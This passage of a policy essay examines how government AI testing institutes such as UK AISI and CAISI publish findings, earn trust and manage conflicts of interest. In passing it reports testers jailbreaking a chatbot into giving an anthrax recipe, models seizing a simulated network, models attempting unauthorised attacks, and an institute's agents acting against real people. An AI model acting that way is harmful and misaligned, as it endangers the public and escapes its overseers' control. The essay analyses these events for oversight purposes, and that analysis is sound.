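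They also appeal to history. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds brought down major websites, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, built safer browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster. Tools that find flaws far faster than people can have been free for years, and defenders have used them well. The comparison is fair for finding flaws, but those tools could not then break into a network unaided, as some of the agents of 2026 could.

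Preferring defences to restrictions also works only if somebody builds the defences. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this takes legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US government is not known for any of these. Politicians are tempted by restrictions partly because they are easier to impose. If a rural hospital cannot afford to repair its network, delaying a dangerous model may be the only protection it gets for a while.

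Someone can support the policy without believing that AI is ordinary. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right, because the West should not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A supporter of a race plan could accept that reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to measure the balance between attack and defence in each field, instead of attack alone. For cyber-attacks, governments could usefully start by recording how long hospitals and utilities take to fix a flaw after testers report it. If most fix it before open models can exploit it, defences can probably do the job of a release gate. If repairs take years, the case for holding back the most dangerous models is much stronger.

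## Informing and reassuring the public

When the British government launched its testing institute in November 2023, it promised the public "peace of mind" that they could enjoy the benefits of AI safely. It also gave the institute a mission to prevent surprise from rapid advances. These aims can conflict, because a tester that spots a dangerous advance early gives people a reason to worry.

A testing institute can honestly tell people which models it has examined, which harms it looked for and what it found, and it can promise to publish bad news. It cannot honestly say that AI as a whole is safe, because it does not see every model. UK AISI also cannot promise that anyone will act on its findings. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

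An accurate statement can still reassure people about the wrong thing. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*, the Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before. Neither point showed whether Anthropic's model was safe. The reply was also doubtful reassurance about OpenAI's model, because later that month UK AISI published simulations in which Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier models had.

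### Feeling safe, having grounds to, and accepting who decides

Public trust in AI and the trustworthiness of the technology can each fall without the other changing. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* warned of a loss of both "trust in and trustworthiness of" the technology. Ministers tend not to separate the two. "Trust in AI isn't a choice – it's a necessity," said the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a later statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in December 2025.

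Reassurance means people feel safer. Warranted trust means they have good grounds for relying on something. Legitimacy means they accept someone's right to decide, even when they dislike the decision.

Suppose a health service introduces a chatbot that tells parents whether a child's fever needs a doctor. Government scientists have checked only whether the model would help someone build a weapon, but the minister announces simply that they have tested it. Parents are reassured without good grounds, and neither they nor their representatives have had any say in whether a chatbot should do this job.

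A hospital could instead run a careful trial and find that the chatbot misses fewer serious illnesses than the telephone nurses do. Parents would then have good reason to rely on it. But if the hospital published the trial only in a medical journal, few parents would feel safer, and many might object that a hospital and a software company had decided this by themselves.

Legitimacy can also exist on its own. Parliament might debate the chatbot, leave the decision to the health minister and give parents a way to complain. Even opponents could accept that the minister had the right to decide. But if nobody had run the trial yet, they would still have good reason to be anxious.

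Testing mainly helps with warranted trust. A trial can measure how often the chatbot misses an illness, but not how many misses a country should accept. The committee wants government to make that kind of decision and be accountable to Parliament for it. The testers need to be accountable too, and in the summer of 2026 UK AISI was slow to answer to MPs. On 7 September the same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request to meet had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. During that time the institute's own agents had acted against real people and organisations.

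### What a poll can tell a government

Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, and almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly while 2% think too slowly. The president's hostility to guardrails therefore seems unpopular even in his own party. But Wiblin does not name the pollster or give the sample or the exact questions. Some respondents could have taken "safety rules" to mean compulsory testing and others age limits for chatbots, so the figures are better evidence of a general mood than of support for any particular policy.

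Even a poll that asked directly about government testing would show only whether people want it, not whether it changes how much they trust a product. British ministers are counting on testing to increase trust when they present UK AISI as helping AI to spread.

An experiment could find out. Researchers would give everyone the same description of a chatbot, then randomly assign people to one of four versions of the ending:

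- no mention of testing
- a statement that a government institute had tested the chatbot
- a statement that the institute had looked for a list of named faults and found none
- a statement that the institute had found a serious fault, which the developer had not fixed

If the word "tested" alone raised trust as much as the good result did, people would be responding to the institute's name rather than its evidence. A government should worry even more if trust rose among people who had read about the unfixed fault. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in trust from 50% to 55%, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or about 390 for a rise to 60%.

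### Choosing what to publish

An institute first has to decide whether to name the model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes UK AISI staff trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. It refused until they sent it thousands of automated prompts, and then it gave them a recipe. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

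Naming the chatbot before the weakness was fixed would have told criminals which one to try. But withholding the name also spared the developer embarrassment and kept customers from choosing another product. The name might have helped customers less than it seems, since the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. If a fault lets a chatbot give out a weapons recipe, it seems right to withhold the name until the developer has fixed it. Customers need the name much sooner if the fault exposes their personal data, because they can protect themselves by no longer using the chatbot.

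Governments also have to choose when to publish. UK AISI's first public results, in May 2024, covered five publicly available models, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, and users had already been exposed to the problem for some time. In April 2026, the institute published its findings on Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the company was withholding from the general public.

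Publishing test results before a model launches gives buyers and network defenders the most time to prepare. But it also reveals the developer's plans, and a developer that shares its models voluntarily could respond by withdrawing access. An institute could avoid this by publishing on launch day, though its findings might then look like part of the developer's advertising.

The institute also has to decide what to withhold. It should keep a working attack secret, but it can usually publish how it ran the test, what the test cost and what went wrong. Outsiders' lack of this information has been a growing problem in the United States since CAISI halted its public reports.

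UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on a new cyber range, "Zero Energy", shows how much an institute can disclose. The range simulates the well-protected network of a fictional research company, and its designers did not deliberately include a route for attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats. The testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was on duty, and some of Windows' defences were off because they did not work well in the simulation.

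The institute also admitted that an error in its router settings had let the models reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. It says in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, that it will correct the error and test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

UK AISI was less careful with its summary, calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes what the models can do once they are inside an undefended network, since better tools or a larger budget could only help them. It is not a floor for what they could do to a real company, where they would first have to get in and then avoid the people monitoring the network. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre put this better when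 he called the result a significant step up but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

"No evidence of danger" causes the opposite problem. It could describe the result of 1,000 careful tests or one hurried afternoon of testing, and many readers will take it to mean "safe" either way. The table gives fuller wordings for this and other short statements. The first two rows use invented results, and the last two describe real UK AISI findings.

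| Short statement | What a reader may conclude | A fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| "We tested the model before release." | It passed. | "We tested for help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and found two faults. The developer says it has fixed both. We have checked one of the repairs." |
| "We found no evidence that it can carry out this attack." | It cannot. | "It failed all 100 attempts, with its safeguards off. It could still succeed up to about 3% of the time, or more often with better tools." |
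| "Safeguards are improving." | Safeguards now work. | "Getting past one model's safeguards took seven hours, where an earlier model's took 10 minutes. We got past both." |
| "The models broke into a hardened network." | They can break into my company. | "They took control of a simulated network with no defenders on duty, after our error let them start inside it." |

Journalists will still shorten a careful statement. Computer Weekly's headline for UK AISI's December 2025 findings, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, was accurate, but readers had to read further into the article to learn that the institute had bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. An institute cannot write the headlines, but it can make the main limit on a finding harder to cut by stating it in the same sentence as the finding.

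### The letter to the Prime Minister

In late November 2026 a cyber-attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* gives Politico's account of what happened next. According to one of Politico's sources, Andy Burnham then asked UK AISI to write a letter setting out its gravest concerns, in time for his appearance before a committee of MPs. On Saturday 28 November he called Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He and his staff also worked on a set of principles for AI that weekend.

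The AI Security Institute's (2026) four-page letter is dated 29 November. Burnham's office published it on the afternoon of the 30th, the day of the hearing. The Straits Times quotes the institute's view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". The institute also wrote that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". Burnham read aloud the institute's admission that it was highly uncertain whether AI would outrun human control, and told the MPs that the outlook was not "all doom".

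He then proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 countries to agree at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. 10 Downing Street describes four guardrails. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also offered UK AISI's help to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluation.

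The government said that UK AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in December 2026. They had not been published when Politico reported on them on 4 December. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) had described more modest plans in October. The institute hoped to work with developers on practices that "could later inform formal technical standards", and said it was not trying to impose requirements. Andrew Strait, who led its work on society's resilience until August, told Politico that full standards would take years to develop. A document published before the Miami meeting would therefore probably contain proposals for discussion and few rules that an inspector could apply.

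British officials expect to promote the four guardrails in private conversations at Miami, where the programme is unlikely to include a separate session on technology. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. Burnham has said that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards, but detailed negotiations will not begin until the new year.

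The Compact also has to fit with what the G20 has already agreed. In September all its members, including Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles, which are non-binding American guidelines. Leaders are due to adopt them formally in December. The principles advise governments not to create new regulatory bodies for AI, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Independent checks could still follow this advice if existing institutes or private evaluators carried them out.

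It is less clear how independent those checks would be. Some people in the British government told Politico that they envisage starting with standards that companies could largely oversee themselves, and leaving any formal global agreement until later. AI companies had offered the G7 countries a shared standards scheme in the summer. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised leaders to accept it only if governments and civil society helped to set the standards and somebody could enforce them. The same advice applies to the Compact, because a company overseeing its own compliance is not an independent check.

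### Whether to believe an alarm

The letter did not reassure people, but it may have given them better reason to trust the institute. If a tester publishes only good news, readers cannot tell whether the models are safe or the tester is afraid to report problems. They learn no more from a tester that always raises the alarm.

Suppose people think there is a 50% chance that AI is slipping out of control. A careful institute would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where control was slipping and 10% of cases where it was not, so its alarm should raise their estimate to 89%. An institute that enjoyed attention might raise the alarm in 90% of cases where control was slipping and 60% of cases where it was not, so its alarm should raise their estimate only to 60%.

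Nobody knows the real rates for UK AISI, but its record offers some clues. A year before the letter, it reported that models had shown no spontaneous harmful behaviour in its tests and that some safeguards had become much stronger. It had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve "Zero Energy", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but the first model it tried succeeded. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told the Guardian. The admission was embarrassing for a body that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had set up so that Britain would not be "caught off guard". But the forecast underestimated the models, which counts against the idea that the institute habitually exaggerates.

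The AI Security Institute has also reported its own failures, including its agents' attacks on real people. It was able to resume most of its testing by 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Readers who learn from a laboratory that it lost control of its experiments may reasonably trust it less, but they have more reason to believe its other reports.

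A sceptic can point to the institute's interests. A frightening letter helps to justify spending like the extra £500 million that the latest Budget put into frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If Politico's source is right, Burnham also asked specifically for the gravest concerns, so the letter was not meant to be a balanced assessment. Some officials told Politico that he mainly wanted news for a 90-minute hearing, but his allies deny this.

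The letter could still be right, and the published results on "Zero Energy" support its claim that abilities are rising quickly. But they do not show that people are losing control of AI, because the testers had told the models to attack the network. The institute could make its next warning easier to believe by publishing such assessments on fixed dates, whether or not a minister has asked for one. When a minister has asked, it could print the request beside its answer.

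### Approval that a product has not earned

Official testing can also make a product look better than it is. In the earlier example of a release gate, the test identified four of the five dangerous models among 100, and the authority kept those four off the market. UK AISI and CAISI cannot block a release. If developers ignored the results, all 100 models, including the five dangerous ones, would go on sale just as they would have without testing, but each could be labelled "tested by the government".

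Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that developers act on the results. Xander Davies, who leads attacks on models' safeguards at UK AISI, told the New York Times that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and then report back. If developers repaired three of the four dangerous models that the test caught, only two of the 100 on sale would be dangerous. That would benefit the public, but customers could not tell which two were dangerous unless the institute retested the models and published the results.

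UK AISI also publishes measurements rather than awarding certificates. A developer would struggle to advertise a report that testers broke its safeguards in six hours. It is much easier to advertise that a test took place, and CAISI's silence leaves companies with little else to cite. Abolishing official tests would not help, because customers would then have only the developer's word.

A better remedy is to control how people use the institute's name. An access agreement could require a developer that mentions a government test to print the test's main findings and limits alongside the mention, and ministers could follow the same rule. The Cabinet Office could still have cited the Astra test in September, but it would have had to say what the testers had found so far and whether they had seen the Anthropic model the question was about.

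## Where the jobs conflict inside one institute

An institute can publish the limits of its tests alongside the results only if its government allows it. In June 2026, American security officials told CAISI to stop publishing while they set up their own classified tests. The dispute was partly about who should run the tests, but it also arose because one small office was asked both to warn the public and to keep secrets. Better management could remove some conflicts like this, but others are inherent in the jobs and would recur under any director.

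### Threat assessment and public information

Publishing a dangerous finding warns the people at risk but also helps criminals, so officials who assess threats would usually prefer to withhold it until the problem is fixed.

Before CAISI was ordered to stop publishing, the White House had already forced out its new director, Collin Burns, in April after four days in the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with that company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed its six-day-old announcement of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and it did not immediately explain why, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The White House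 had reportedly told CAISI to take the announcement down until Executive Order 14409 was ready.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. About a week later, the press reported that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told CAISI to halt its public assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI kept testing models and advising other agencies. Some officials resented Cairncross' growing influence because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Rivalry between offices may therefore have contributed to the halt as much as any need for secrecy did.

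The first objection from Congress came from a Republican senator, Ted Budd (2026), who asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's involvement, but argued that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to justify the halt, the deleted announcement and the changes of director. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had told it to study them in the AI Action Plan.

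The halt was only partial, since CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint results with UK AISI on Kimi K3 six days later. Both reports served the race with China. According to TechInformed, the Kimi K3 report gave each Chinese model its own score on "The Last Ones" but averaged the leading American models. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, against 28.5 for the American group. The average did not show which American model was the most dangerous. However, the GLM-5.2 report named the American models, so CAISI was not following a consistent rule.

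Burns' successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Khanna's letter says both that Fall resigned and that the White House reportedly ousted him. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

By then CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to an office of the White House, according to two former officials quoted in PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear the arrangement could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. PBS also reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The halt might apply only to its work on American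 models, since the July reports on Chinese models came out after it began.

Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, because withholding a report can itself reveal something. Suppose CAISI tests 10 models and finds two of them dangerous. If it withholds only those two reports, everyone can work out which models are dangerous. If it also withholds four reports on harmless models, each of the six unreported models has a one in three chance of being dangerous. If it withholds all 10, the chance is one in five, the same as the overall rate. Officials who want to hide which models are dangerous therefore have a reason to withhold reports on harmless models too.

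But UK AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and still publishes results for named models, while keeping its most sensitive tasks secret. With better management, CAISI could have done the same and avoided most of its silence. The conflict is unavoidable only for the few findings that would help an attacker even if published without details.

### National advantage and international checking

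If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the first government to test it can fix its own systems before anyone else knows about the flaws. Supporters of a race therefore want American agencies to see American models first. International checking requires foreign testers to see those models too, preferably before release.

Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model when the model launched at the beginning of September. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to The Indian Express.

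On 24 September Politico reported that Cairncross' office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and one other person, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* describes the companies' choice as either shutting out one of the world's best-funded government testers or risking annoying the White House. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* gives the official's explanation.

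| Party | What it said | What it left unclear | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administration, through an unnamed official | The United States reviews every new frontier model from an American company first, and secures its own systems before sharing the model with partners | How long a review takes | Mint |
| Anthropic | Only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and it was working with the US government to widen access | Whether it was following the White House's request or had made its own decision | enikos.gr |
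| OpenAI | It declined to comment | Whether it withheld any model | Business Standard |
| British government | UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies, and in October it was testing the latest models | Whether it had lost access to anything besides Mythos 5.1, and whether it ever received that model | Business Standard and The Indian Express |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between Politico's story and a Telegraph story of 11 October about a White House U-turn. UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since the start of September, so it must have waited longer for that model.

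Other details are hard to reconcile. The American official described a policy for every new frontier model, yet UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American agencies had already finished with Astra, or perhaps the policy was less strict than the official made it sound. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two occasions within a month when Anthropic declined to submit a model, while the other accounts name only Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported request did not mention Google. UK AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence that it had access to OpenAI's models again.

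Allies could make this conflict much smaller by managing it better. The two governments could test a model at the same time, or the Americans could set themselves a deadline. The two governments worked together on Kimi K3 in July, when neither had an American company's secrets to protect. But a White House that wants to stay ahead will still want to see models first, and Britain has no leading developer of its own to use as leverage. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology should be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

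Such an arrangement would not work between rivals. A US government that aims to stay ahead of China will not give Chinese testers its best unreleased models, and without access to those models China cannot check what the United States has built.

### Gates and voluntary access

A company that would let an institute test its model to give advice may refuse if the institute also judges the model. According to Hindustan Times, analysts told the Wall Street Journal in June that Executive Order 14409 could change how developers plan their releases if they fear that security officials will call a model risky and delay its release.

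This fear can arise whenever a tester shares its findings with someone who has the power to block a model, even if the tester lacks that power. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's technology days before the Commerce Department forced that technology offline in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The article suggests that the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among the president's advisers. Even so, Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably ask what CAISI would do with its findings next time.

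Even a small risk of delay could put a developer off cooperating. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, letting advisers in gained the developer $8 million, and a five-week delay cost it $250 million. It would therefore cooperate only if doing so raised the chance of a delay by less than 3.2 percentage points. If CAISI's findings led another agency to hold back one model in 20, the expected cost would be $12.5 million, and the developer would do better to refuse.

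The calculation changes if the government can act without the tests. A company that shuts CAISI out may still receive an order based on a customer's complaint, and it will have lost the chance to fix the fault quietly. Cooperating would be worth another $5 million to the company if it made a five-week block two percentage points less likely.

This may help explain why OpenAI was asking for a stronger CAISI in the same weeks that the White House was tightening its control of testing. So far, the evidence for this conflict is mostly analysts' expectations. The one well-documented case of a developer withholding a model from an institute followed pressure from a government.

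Good management would not remove the conflict while access is voluntary. An institute could promise to use its findings only for advice, but it could hardly keep that promise if it found that a model would help someone start a pandemic. Even a legal duty to submit models would not make a developer's engineers volunteer the doubts they might share with a friendly adviser.

### Secret thresholds and predictable rules

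A developer can plan for a release gate if it knows what test result would keep its model off the market. But keeping a cyber threshold secret hides the NSA's worries from foreign governments and makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just below the threshold.

Suppose a developer can measure its model on a similar test and believes the secret threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90 points. A model that scores 60 has a 25% chance of being over the threshold. To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to hold the model to 52 points. If the threshold was really 80, the developer would have given up 28 points of ability that the NSA did not want to restrict. A less careful developer would build the stronger model and hope it was under the threshold.

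Developers can ask the government before release whether a model is covered, but by then they may have spent most of the money. The answer would matter a great deal if Congress used the same secret test to decide which models could be blocked from release.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a different part of the order, which has the NSA's director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. Outsiders know to discount the result affected by UK AISI's router error in "Zero Energy" because the institute disclosed the error. If the NSA made a similar error, a developer might never find out why its model had been designated.

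Many institutions both write and apply a standard. Universities, for example, set and mark exams, but they publish a syllabus and hear appeals. The order has no public criteria even for the "trusted partners" that receive models early, so a rejected power company could not show that it qualified.

Developers have already faced an unpredictable decision. On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, using export-control powers that are separate from the order's voluntary framework. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. Some partners regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June after private negotiations. These details come from a U.S. Senate letter (2026) by five Democrats, who say the government first cited an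 undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow jailbreak.

The senators asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable ability, and what notice and right of appeal a company would have. They also argued that customers who cannot predict when an American model will become unavailable may choose a Chinese one. As evidence, they cited a Chinese developer whose share price roughly doubled after the suspension, but they did not show that the suspension caused the rise.

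Some companies know more about the new framework than the public does. Fortune (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and sent in edits, and a White House official said many more companies were involved. But the administration later refused to give key documents to a non-profit, the Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement reached in September after a lawsuit. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came from Cairncross' office. If leading developers can read the draft and send in edits, protecting the NSA's secrets cannot be the reason for withholding every page from everyone else.

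Most of this conflict can therefore be managed. The NSA has to keep its test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, secret. It could still publish its deadlines, the kinds of harm it tests for and how to challenge a result. Someone else with clearance could check its work.

### Treaty inspectors and intelligence officers

An inspector under a halt treaty and an intelligence officer would both want to see a rival's data centres, training records and unreleased models. They might ask identical questions, so the host could not tell from an inspector's behaviour whether the inspector was checking compliance or gathering intelligence. A nervous host would limit access, and the other side could take those limits as a sign of cheating.

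No AI treaty has tested this yet, so the evidence is indirect. CAISI's duties already include assessing adversaries' systems. In October President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the task force that coordinates federal AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Beijing would have good reason to assume that anything an American tester saw in a Chinese laboratory would reach Clayton's agencies.

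Britain hopes to be more acceptable to both sides. Cavanaugh and Camilleri consider UK AISI unusually well placed to act as an honest broker, partly because neither AI superpower created it. Chinese officials might not be convinced. Transformer reports that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British electronic intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director in September 2025. UK AISI has also helped CAISI to assess a Chinese model. Links with intelligence agencies probably make the institute better at judging cyber threats, but they would make it less acceptable as an inspector.

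Confidentiality rules and mixed teams would reduce leaks but not remove the suspicion, because inspectors cannot forget what they have seen when they return to their own governments. MIRI's draft treaty would use international staff, but the same suspicion would arise when they pass their findings to Washington and Beijing. Because the conflict comes from the jobs themselves, a government that wants to assess its rival as a threat will have to use different people for that assessment and for inspections.

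### Promoting an industry while testing it

CAISI has to look for faults in American models and also help the companies that make them. When Howard Lutnick relaunched the centre in 2025, he told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to secure American dominance of international standards. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) argues that the relaunch turned an institute meant for academics, civil society and companies into one that serves industry. Oduro adds that the tension predates the relaunch, because NIST has always been part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth.

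Suppose CAISI finds that an American model helps users attack hospital networks. If CAISI publishes the finding, the European Commission could cite it as grounds to restrict the model in Europe. CAISI would then have contributed to the kind of foreign regulation it is supposed to prevent. It could avoid this by telling only the developer, but then European hospitals would not get the warning.

It is hard to show that this pressure has changed CAISI's results. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The difference might mean that CAISI is a gentler tester, but UK AISI also has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, and CAISI may have given the companies findings that they could not publish. CAISI's published comparisons have also sometimes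 favoured Chinese models.

Trump's AI task force, higher up in the government, has the same two aims. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that its goal was "to make sure that we continue to win" and to do so responsibly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also said that the government would not simply wait for companies to report on their own work. A good test can serve both aims over several years, because customers are more likely to buy from an industry whose faults become known early. The aims conflict most in the week before a launch, when a bad report reduces a company's sales immediately and any benefit to the industry's reputation is years away.

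A careful director could protect the testers from some of this pressure, for example by fixing publication dates in advance. But the director answers to a Commerce Secretary whose job includes helping American companies sell abroad, and CAISI's directors in 2026 were not in office long enough to provide that protection. A testing institute does not need to promote the industry. Lutnick added that duty, and he or a successor could remove it.

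## Dividing the jobs among several bodies

When the jobs themselves conflict, a government needs separate teams or organisations, and each needs testers and time with the model. Skilled testers are scarce, so the number needed for one evaluation limits how many groups a government can divide the work among.

### What one evaluation takes

UK AISI has roughly six to eight times CAISI's $10 million a year and more than three times its staff, which leaves it about twice as much money per employee to spend on computing, research grants or pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI still pays less than the private sector, but they credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

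The table estimates the work needed to fully evaluate one new frontier model. The staffing figures are assumptions, and the four kinds of test run at the same time.

| Stage | People | Weeks | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing access and setting up the model securely | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cyber tasks and ranges, including elicitation and reading the records | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Written tests in biology and chemistry | 3 | 3 | 9 |
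| Safeguard tests | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Tests for behaviour that could lead to loss of control | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Analysis, review and report | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 13 at the busiest | 8 | 59 |

If a tester works 44 weeks a year and costs $250,000 with overheads, the evaluation's 59 person-weeks cost about $335,000. CAISI completes roughly two evaluations a month. If each took 59 person-weeks, the work would occupy 32 people, and CAISI's whole budget would pay for only 40. Most of its evaluations were therefore probably much smaller than this one.

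Computing adds little to the cost of testing if the testers use the developer's servers. At the price UK AISI reported for Opus 4.6, about $85 for 100 million tokens, an evaluation that used 10 billion tokens would cost $8,500. Holding the weights costs far more. Even 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, though an institute can use the same chips for many models.

Eight weeks is also longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Testing alone would take nearly all of those 30 days, so staff would have to set up beforehand and write the report afterwards.

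A small institute can save effort by testing in two stages. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that France's national institute recommends working out which decision the results will inform, then starting with light tests. If CAISI gave each of 24 models a screening test of 10 person-weeks and fully evaluated only eight, it would need about half as much staff time as it would to fully evaluate all 24. But a quick test could miss a dangerous model, especially one whose capabilities appear only with careful elicitation.

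### Six ways to divide the work

The next table compares six designs by the work each would add to the 59 person-weeks. It assumes that a decision-making body needs two people for two weeks to study a result, that an outside assessor repeats a quarter of the tests, and that a state repeats one in 10 private audits.

| Design | Extra work per model | Conflict it eases | Problem it creates |
|---|---|---|---|
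| One institute with internal walls | 6 person-weeks, for a second report | Secrecy and public information | One director and one minister still control both teams |
| A measurement body and two separate deciders | 8 person-weeks | Measuring a model and judging it | Deciders may misread results |
| A civilian and a classified tester | 26 person-weeks, for a second set-up, cyber test and report | Secrecy and public information | Two official answers, and more work for the developer |
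| An outside assessor, such as a federally funded research centre | About 22 person-weeks | Setting a standard and applying it | Delay, and dependence on the agency that pays |
| Licensed private auditors | About 6 person-weeks for the state, while developers pay for the audits | Promoting an industry and testing it | The auditor depends on the company it examines |
| A shared international body | None, and members could avoid repeating each other's tests | National advantage and international checking | Every member must trust it with secrets |

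The easiest change for a single institute is to separate its own teams. One team would work with the intelligence agencies, and another would publish its own tests without seeing the first team's files. Outsiders could then infer nothing about the classified findings from a missing report. But separate teams inside CAISI would not have stopped the White House from halting publication, because it would have had authority over both. A small institute would also struggle to split a biology team of three.

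Separating measurement from decisions gives more protection. American air safety works roughly this way. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides whether to act on them. An AI institute with a role like the Board's could report an awkward result without having to defend a ban. The decision-makers would still need technical staff of their own, or they might overlook something like the router error in UK AISI's "Zero Energy" test. The separation would do little to reassure developers that share their models voluntarily, since they would expect the findings to reach the people who can block a release.

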